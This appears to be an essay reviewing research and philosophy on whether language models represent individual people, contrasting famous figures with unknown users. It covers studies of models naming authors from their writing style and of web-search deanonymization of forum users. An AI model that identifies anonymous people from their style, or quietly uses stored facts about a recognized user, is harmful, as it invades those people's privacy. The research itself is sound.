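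Fable 5.2 also gave a confidence level with each answer, and when this was 25 percent or more, it named the right person 87 percent of the time. This largely answers the objection that the model may favor a few names, since giving the same names to everyone would make it wrong far more often across thousands of writers. However, the figures reflect content as well as style, because a review shows what its writer works on and which papers they think the authors should have cited, and a preprint shows even more.

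Success depended on how much the model had stored about the writer. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to rate its familiarity with each writer from the name alone. It recognized 92 percent of stories by writers it rated as well known to it and 20 percent of those by writers it rated as moderately familiar. For writers entirely unknown to it, it was right less than 2 percent of the time, and it recognized none of 91 stories by such writers.

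Models often fail to recall stored facts in one direction, and naming the author of a text seems to require that direction. The reason models can still recognize authors may be that web pages supply both directions. A name at the top of an article comes before the text, while a signature, or a reply that mentions the author, comes after it. When the name comes after the text, the model has to predict it from the writing, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be necessary. Nobody has tested this explanation.

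A model that can search the web may be able to identify people it didn't learn about in training. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), models with web search correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, and 90 percent of the names they gave were right. These users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. The models also identified 9 of 33 scientists who had described their past research in published interviews, as far as the researchers could check by hand.

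These results depend on information outside the model. Whatever a search finds is added to the context as text, which makes it in-context information, like the nurse's own words. When Fable 5.2 recognizes someone without a search, it relies on parametric knowledge.

### Recognition without being asked

In all of these tests, someone asked the model for a name, so they don't show whether a model recognizes a user during an ordinary conversation and lets this affect its replies. Piper writes that Claude recognizes its user after a few substantial exchanges, but her tests don't show this, because in each one she asked who the author was. She also mentions that academics and other researchers have reported being identified in the middle of a chat. Without the conversations, we can't tell whether those users had asked, or had given details that made the answer easy.

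Stevens found that Claude denied knowing anything about its user when asked directly in a new chat. The chat contained hardly any of Stevens's writing, so there was little to recognize, and the denial is not evidence that Claude was hiding something.

Models use information about people without being asked, such as an applicant's famous name or a user's inferred income. This is indirect evidence that a model that recognized a user from their writing style would probably use what it knew about them too.

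But recognition may take deliberate reasoning. Desai and colleagues varied how much Fable 5.2 reasoned before answering. More reasoning raised accuracy only from 88 to 89 percent for Reddit users the model had rated as very familiar, but from 8 to 38 percent for those it had rated as a little familiar. To recognize the second group, the model apparently has to consider and compare candidates, which it has no reason to do when someone wants advice about a sick dog. Automatic recognition is more plausible for the very familiar users, though the prompt asked for a name in their case too.

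A direct test could use the follow-up questions that Choi and colleagues used to measure revealed beliefs. Suppose Piper asks a model, without giving her name, where she might publish an essay about schools. A model that treated her as Piper might take into account where she already works. Researchers could then put the same request in someone else's words to see whether her style made the difference. A second comparison, as in the matched-user test, would use a message from a journalist with similar interests who has published little. If only Piper's own message produced answers that depended on facts about her that were not in the conversation, the model would have used its stored knowledge of her without being asked.

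Researchers with access to the activations could look for the state that appears when a prompt names Piper, check whether it also appears at the end of her unsigned message, and suppress it to see whether the answers change. Entity cells might not be the right place to look, since these cells respond at the end of a name and are mostly in the early layers. Style is spread over a whole passage, and a model may need many more layers to recognize it. None of the studies of author recognition looked inside the models.

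### Known individuals who give no name

A person is a known individual if the model's weights contain information about them, whether or not they have introduced themselves. Piper was a known individual even in a private chat with memory switched off. At the beginning, the model lacked a cue to retrieve the stored information, but her writing could supply one. The nurse could write just as distinctively for as long as she liked, but the weights contained nothing about her to retrieve.

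A model can therefore come to recognize a previously unknown user during a conversation. Before it recognizes Piper, it has only what her message contains and what usually goes with those details. Afterwards, it can also use facts that she hasn't mentioned and that don't follow from her age, occupation or interests. The model may recognize a very familiar writer from a paragraph. It can't recognize most people without a search, and for those in between, recognition depends on the text, the model and how long the model reasons.

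In any experiment that uses real people as unknown users, a probe may predict the occupation of someone who publishes a lot because the model has recognized them, and the result would look like an inference from the conversation. A high text floor would not reveal this, because simple features of the text don't contain the facts the model has stored about the person. Researchers could give the model the participants' names in a separate conversation, ask how well it knows them, and analyze the familiar ones separately. Usernames need the same check, since Fable 5.2 could often name the account behind a comment by a very active Reddit user.

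Recognition can also be wrong. When Claude mistook a friend's messages for Piper's, any facts about Piper it then used would have been false of the friend. Wang and Song found the same kind of error with people who share a celebrity's name. A user can see that a name is ambiguous, but someone who writes like a famous author may not know why the model has begun to make assumptions about them.

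## What links a state to the actual person, and whether the criteria should differ

When two nurses send a model the same message, the model computes the same activations for both. Nothing inside the model then determines which nurse a state is about, so that must depend on how the state arose. Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about names, and some have applied it to language models.

### Names and their histories

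Most people who talk about Barack Obama have never met him. One explanation of how they refer to him is that speakers associate a name with a description, and the name refers to whoever fits it. This view goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Saul Kripke argued against it in *Naming and Necessity* on the grounds that a speaker can refer to Richard Feynman by name while knowing only that he was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann.

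Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a sharper example. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. It was Gödel who proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. According to the description theory, he would instead be saying something true about Gödel, because Gödel fits the only description Luke has.

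In Kripke's account, a name starts with an event such as parents naming a baby, and then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who says "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Each speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

Hilary Putnam made a related point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers seems like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". The word still refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each population has been using the word for the liquid on its own planet.

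Views like this, which hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, are called externalist. If externalism also holds for a model's internal states, the same activations can be about one nurse in her conversation and about the other nurse in hers. The matched-user test would then measure how much individual detail a state contains, but it could not determine whom the state is about.

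### Whether a model's words refer

Ants that happen to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand have said nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that produces the sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke. The strings in the model's training data have histories that lead back to Peano, and Luke has no other contact with him either. This weakens the common argument that a model is like the ants because it receives only strings of symbols and has no contact with the world. In their view, the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name. They leave open whether it does, partly because membership may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does.

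Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that the names a model uses can refer even if the model has no intentions. In Koch's reading of Kripke, a speaker's intention ensures that new uses of a name continue the old ones. The speaker needs this intention when first picking up the name. After that, new uses continue the old ones as long as the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. Training serves the same purpose for a model by adjusting it to use names as its training texts do.

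Koch also applies the argument to a rival theory by Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. A model's counterpart to this information would be what it has learned about the words that surround the name, and the source would be the person described in the texts it learned from.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that history alone can't select a referent. It can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in the word's history on Earth, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, which was present wherever H₂O was. Something else has to single out one of the many things in a word's history, and for Kripke that requires speakers' intentions. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference turned out not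 to need them, but doubts that either is true. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* likewise denies that deferring to other speakers could replace intentions.

Names of people raise the same difficulty. The history of the name "Obama" in the training data includes Obama, but also the presidency and the journalists who wrote about him. Koch's appeal to training partly answers this. Writers used the name for the man and not for his office, and a model has to follow that difference to predict their words well. For example, it will complete "Obama was born in" with a city, which it would not do for the presidency. The writers' intentions select the man, and training passes on the result. The two sides still disagree about whether that is enough.

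Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words in just the same way as their training texts, because they learn from statistics about words, and a model without vision can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Even so, Green argues, a model's words keep their usual meaning if its output is sensitive to grammar. Similarly, someone who speaks no Swahili can repeat a Swahili sentence about a barking dog, with some sense of which word is the noun, and the words keep their usual meaning. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act.

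Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that training can continue a practice by a different mechanism, and that the causal theory never required speakers to perceive what they name. But phatic acts do seem to require an intention, since a cough that sounds like "go" is not a use of the word. Grammar also can't connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, Koch has not referred to that person.

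*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that training does not link a model to chains of speakers, since the texts serve only as data about word sequences. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence. It proposes instead that the words refer because designers built the system to give true and relevant answers. In an example close to the nurse's case, a father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends it an automatic message addressed to "SAMUEL". The name refers to whichever of them filled in the bank's form, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

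### Someone the training data never mentioned

Chains that run through the training data can't reach the nurse. The closest published discussion is *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024). They begin with the view that a model is a tool for passing on human writing, like a library or a photocopier, and that its words get all their meaning from that writing. They argue that this view can account for most new sentences, but that new names are a problem for it.

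Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no text in the training data had used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes them, so the things named are new as well. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this task and worked out what would follow if they did.

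If the model has no intentions, the reference has to come from someone else's intentions. One paper considers four possible sources and finds a problem with each.

| Whose intentions might supply the reference | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave feedback during training | Models without this feedback could probably do the task well enough |
| The model's creators, much as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to be temperatures | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and only one team's copy would produce meaningful words |
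| The person who wrote the prompt | If a random process happened to produce the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre |
| The reader | A reader could understand the same words if the wind had formed them in sand, where they would mean nothing |

They find the reader's intentions the most promising of the four, but a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which would also predict how it answers further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, a view that Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. Anyone who finds that view at all plausible should therefore count the case as some evidence that models have intentions.

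The nurse differs from both of their examples because she is new to the model and wrote the message that produced the state. Robespierre appears often in the training data, so the model gets its facts about him in the usual way, and only the name is new. The picture is new, but the model made it.

The objection about random prompts therefore applies differently to unknown users. A random prompt can lead to Robespierre because the model's weights already contain facts about him. But if a random process produced the words "I'm a night-shift nurse in Leeds and my dog is sick", there would be no nurse for the reply to be about. Lederman and Mahowald consider the person's part in producing the prompt unnecessary in the Robespierre case, but it is essential in the nurse's.

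### Words and internal states

Most of this debate is about words, but a word can refer to a person without any internal state that represents them. A photocopy of the name "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, but the copier has no information about him. If the nurse emails her vet and gets the automatic reply "Thank you for your message", the word "your" refers to her, even though the program has not processed anything she wrote.

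A model can also have a state about someone its words never refer to. For example, it might infer the nurse's income and suggest a cheaper vet without mentioning her. Showing that the model's words refer to her is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that it represents her.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. Their conclusion makes it reasonable to ask what an internal state is about, but it doesn't settle how a state comes to be about one person.

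### Mental files and acquaintance

The best-developed theory of how thoughts, as opposed to words, are about particular people uses the idea of a mental file. Cappelen and Dever applied this idea to a credit-scoring system. Goodman's *Mental Files* (2024) reviews the theory and describes three functions of files.

One use of keeping a single file on a person is to combine information about them. Suppose a nurse writes in one message that she sleeps until four in the afternoon and in another that her dog needs a tablet at noon. She has to wake up or find help, but this follows only if both messages are about the same woman. A separate note saying that the two women are the same wouldn't be enough, because the system would still have to match the women in the note with the women in the messages. At some point it has to treat the information as being about one person without a further statement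 that it is, and keeping the information in one file does this.

Files also connect beliefs over time. John Perry compared them to cards on which a teacher writes notes about students. After class, the teacher replaces "has on a red sweater" with "once wore a red sweater", and the card is still about the same student. Finally, files determine whom a thought is about. *Singular Thought* (Recanati, 2009) argues that a file refers through acquaintance, a relation such as seeing someone that supplies the file's information, even if someone else fits that information better.

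Davies notes in *Towards a Theory of Singular Thought About Abstract Mathematical Objects* that philosophers have tended to require causal contact with an object for singular thought about it. The nurse provides this contact by writing. Contact through text alone seems to be enough for people, who can think about a pen pal they have never seen. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people to accept that he can refer to Peano. Izzy could presumably also think about the nurse after reading her message. However, he has a human mind, so the example shows only that having contact through text alone does not prevent such thoughts.

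Causal contact is not enough, for the reason Ostertag gives about water. The nurse caused the model's activations, but so did her phone and her dog's illness. For a state to be about her, the model also has to collect the information that comes from her, keep it separate from what she says about her sister, and update it when she writes again. The binding experiments suggest that models can keep information about different people separate, though the experiments tested named characters, not a user who writes "I".

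Even if a model does all this, its state might pick out the person only by a description, "whoever is writing as the user". Graeme Forbes gives the example of someone who believes that the official winner of the next election will be the candidate with the most votes. That person has no file on the winner, because they have nobody in particular in mind. Goodman has argued that some files contain a privileged description that determines whom they are about. So a state could behave like a file and still refer to the nurse only as "the user".

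The difference would show if the nurse went to bed and her sister continued the chat without saying so. A state about "whoever is writing" would then be about the sister, and most of it would be false. A state that refers to the main source of its information, as Evans proposed for names, would still be about the nurse until enough of the sister's details had replaced hers. A similar puzzle arises when a daughter types her mother's symptoms in the first person, because the daughter is the writer but the information comes from the mother.

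Researchers cannot decide between these descriptions by experimenting on activations, because the model receives the same text either way. But if the sister said who she was, they could check whether the model forms a separate representation of her or mixes her details with the nurse's. The studies of user states described earlier did not include a change of user like this.

Usually, one person writes about herself throughout, and the descriptive and relational readings pick out the same person. Contact is then enough to identify the nurse as the person the state is about, provided the model gathers and updates information about her as a file would. Someone who holds that only a system with intentions can think about a person will still disagree.

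A model's "file" about a person need not be a single place in its activations. Goodman and Aidan Gray argue that minds may sort information by person without storing it in anything like a container. That would fit language models, where facts about a famous person can share a key without forming a unit, and a user's details are spread across the tokens of a conversation.

### One standard or two

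If a model's state can be about Obama or about the nurse, it is natural to hold both claims to the same standard. The best argument for this is that where a system stores information is an implementation detail. Koch points out that a notebook, a computer and a person's memory can all hold the fact that Obama is a former president. Similarly, a company could train a model on the nurse's old messages, which would move her details from the context into the weights. It would be strange if this alone changed whether the model's information was about her.

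Harding's and Yetman's general accounts of representation do not distinguish between representations by where they are stored, so they imply a common standard for famous people and users, though neither compares the two. The weakness of a common standard is that it easily leads to using the same tests for both. Requiring a model to remember someone in the next conversation would rule out every unknown user, and requiring it to recall facts in both directions would rule out many people whom its weights do contain information about.

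One argument for two standards is that recalling facts about a person and following their situation are different abilities. To recall Obama's birthplace, the model has to retrieve the right fact from a cue that may appear in any conversation. To follow the nurse's situation, it has to combine and revise a few details as they arrive. A system can have either ability without the other. An encyclopedia contains facts about Obama but can't follow anyone through a conversation, and a radar can track an aircraft without any record of where it was built.

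Psychologists make a comparable distinction in people. To explain how vision keeps track of things, they use object files, which represent what a person is currently looking at and may work differently from lasting concepts. *Mental files and identity* separates proto-files, which hold only information from the relation they are based on, from conceptual files, which can also hold other information. Goodman cites Michael Murez and colleagues, who warn that nobody has adequately shown that all mental files share the properties of object files.

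These authors were writing about human minds, and none of them proposes two standards for language models. Their distinction also supports the proposal less than it seems to, because proto-files and conceptual files store different information but both refer through relations to things in the world. A model could likewise gather and keep information in different ways without needing different criteria for what makes that information about someone. Two standards would also be awkward to apply, since the standard would have to change if a model recognized its user halfway through a conversation.

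The remaining option is to use the same requirements for famous people and unknown users but test them differently. A requirement is something that must be true of a state, and how researchers test for it depends on what they can change and measure. Koch's argument about names has this form. It requires new uses of a name to continue the old ones, which people achieve through intentions and models through training. Neither Koch nor the other authors apply the idea to famous people and unknown users, so this position is constructed from their work and is not a published view.

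The main risk of using separate tests for famous people and users is that researchers could make the test easier for whichever case was failing. As a safeguard, they could try both sets of tests on an invented person. They could give one copy of a model facts about him through training and another copy the same facts in the prompt, as Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues did with invented celebrities. They would set in advance how well informed each copy should be by varying the number of facts it received. If the two sets of tests then gave very different results for equally good information, at least one set would be measuring something other than the shared requirement.

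With that safeguard, this is the most convincing of the three answers. It keeps the correct point behind a single standard, that storage alone can't determine whom a state is about, while allowing for the differences between recalling and tracking.

### Applying it to the five questions

A state should have to carry more than the surface text only when the claim is that the model has recalled or inferred something. It can be about a person without doing so. Luke's belief about Peano contains only what he read, and it is still about Peano. A state that records only the job the nurse mentioned could be about her in the same way. The requirement for recall or inference is the same for Obama and the nurse, except that the baseline differs.

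The requirement that the model use the state can be the same for famous people and unknown users. A trace of Obama in the weights that never affects an answer is no better a model of him than an unused activation is of the nurse. The only difference is that researchers have fewer interventions to choose from in her case.

The specificity criterion should also stay, as long as it doesn't require a unique description. Luke can think about Peano even though his only description of Peano fits someone else. To meet the criterion, a model has to keep one person's information separate from another's. This is the same for famous people and unknown users, and only the controls differ.

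The question about different cues, like the one about the text, tests for more than aboutness requires. P. F. Strawson pictured a mind as a set of cards, one for each person the thinker can identify. Two cards for the same man are both about him, and a thinker who learns that they are for the same man replaces them with one. Likewise, a model that keeps "Barack Obama" apart from "the 44th president" has two states about one man. To have a single representation of a person, famous or not, the model must therefore have the same state across cues.

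Strawson's picture also suggests a test in which researchers tell the model that two cues pick out the same person and check whether it then combines the information it had under each. The nurse, for example, might paste in an email that mentions a "Sam" and add that she is Sam. For a famous person, the researchers should also put the stored facts into the prompt, as they would to check a failed reversal.

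The most important requirement for a state to be about someone is that it gets its information from that person, through a route the model uses to gather information about individuals. This requirement should be the same for famous people and unknown users, but the evidence for it comes from different places. For Obama, it is in the training texts, which outsiders often can't inspect. For the nurse, it depends on who wrote the message and whether she was describing herself.

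Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test of whether output depends on its source in the right way. They ask whether the output would have been different if the source had been different. Researchers can apply this test to the nurse by changing a detail in her message and running the model again. To apply it to Obama, they would have to train another model on altered texts, which is practical only for small models or invented people.

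Some further differences between the two cases could look like differences in whom a state is about.

| | Obama | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts across conversations | Lasts from her first message to her last |
| Aliases | His name in several languages, "the 44th president" | "I", her first name, "the nurse with the sick dog" |
| Amount of detail | Hundreds of facts | Three or four facts |
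| Correction | New training changes the stored fact | Her next message changes the state |
| Error | The wrong birthplace | "Works nights" after she has moved to days |

A state doesn't have to last long to be about someone, since a person can think about a stranger on a train for a minute and then forget them. Koch observes that any reference a chatbot picks up from a user's messages stays within that chat, unless the company trains on those messages. The model's state about the nurse should persist through the conversation, because otherwise the model can't combine her first message with her twentieth. A claim that the model remembers her the next week needs separate evidence.

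A state can be about a person however little detail it contains, as Luke's single false belief shows. But the amount of detail limits what a tester can conclude. Getting 90 percent of the recorded facts about Obama right is good evidence that a model knows a lot about him, while answering all three questions about the nurse correctly shows only that it kept track of three details.

Correction has to be tested differently for unknown users and famous people. If the nurse writes that she now works days and the model still plans around her night shifts, it has failed to update its information about her. The same test would be misleading for Obama, because a user's statement can't change the weights, and models often accept false statements about famous people. For information stored in the weights, the fair test is whether training on newer texts about a person changes what the model recalls,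 as it should when a footballer moves to another club.

Both kinds of state must be capable of error about the person, and it helps here to distinguish words from states. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave a celebrity's occupation to an ordinary person with the same name. The name in the text referred to the ordinary person, but the information came from texts about the celebrity. Green suggests that a name is ambiguous when the training data contains many uses of it for two people, such as Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate. In some outputs, context determines which person the model's word refers to, but in others there may be no fact about which one it is.

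### Two hard cases

Anna Reed, the invented town councillor, might appear in only two newspaper articles in the training data. If those articles lead a model to write that Anna Reed chairs a planning committee, then by Koch's argument the name refers to her. The weights may still contain too little about her for any test to find a state that is about her. The model might also name a character Anna Reed in a story about local politics because "Anna" and "Reed" are common names. In that case the name would not refer to the councillor, just as "Buguhajorishka" does not refer to a stranger who happens to have that name.

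The two outputs could be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train a second model without the articles and see whether the sentence about the committee became less likely. A person therefore doesn't count as a known individual just because she appears in the training data or because her name appears in an answer.

If Reed then started a chat and introduced herself, the model could build a state about her from her messages, as it does for the nurse. The tests for an unknown user would apply to that state, but any trace the articles had left in the model would need separate evidence.

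The opposite difficulty arises when Kelsey Piper writes to a model that has not yet recognized her. The stored facts about her and the state built from her message both come from Piper, so in Strawson's terms the model has two cards for one person. The model lacks only the information that the cards belong together, so keeping them apart is not a mistake about her. Until it has that information, the state built from her message can pass or fail the tests for an unknown user.

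Recognition would join the two cards, but a mistaken recognition combines information about two different people, as when Claude took a friend's messages for Piper's. On Recanati's view, the state built from the messages would still be about the friend, because the friend wrote them. On a view like Evans's, enough stored facts about Piper could eventually make it a state about her. On either view, advice that relied on the facts about Piper would still go to the friend, so a tester should judge its accuracy against the friend's life.
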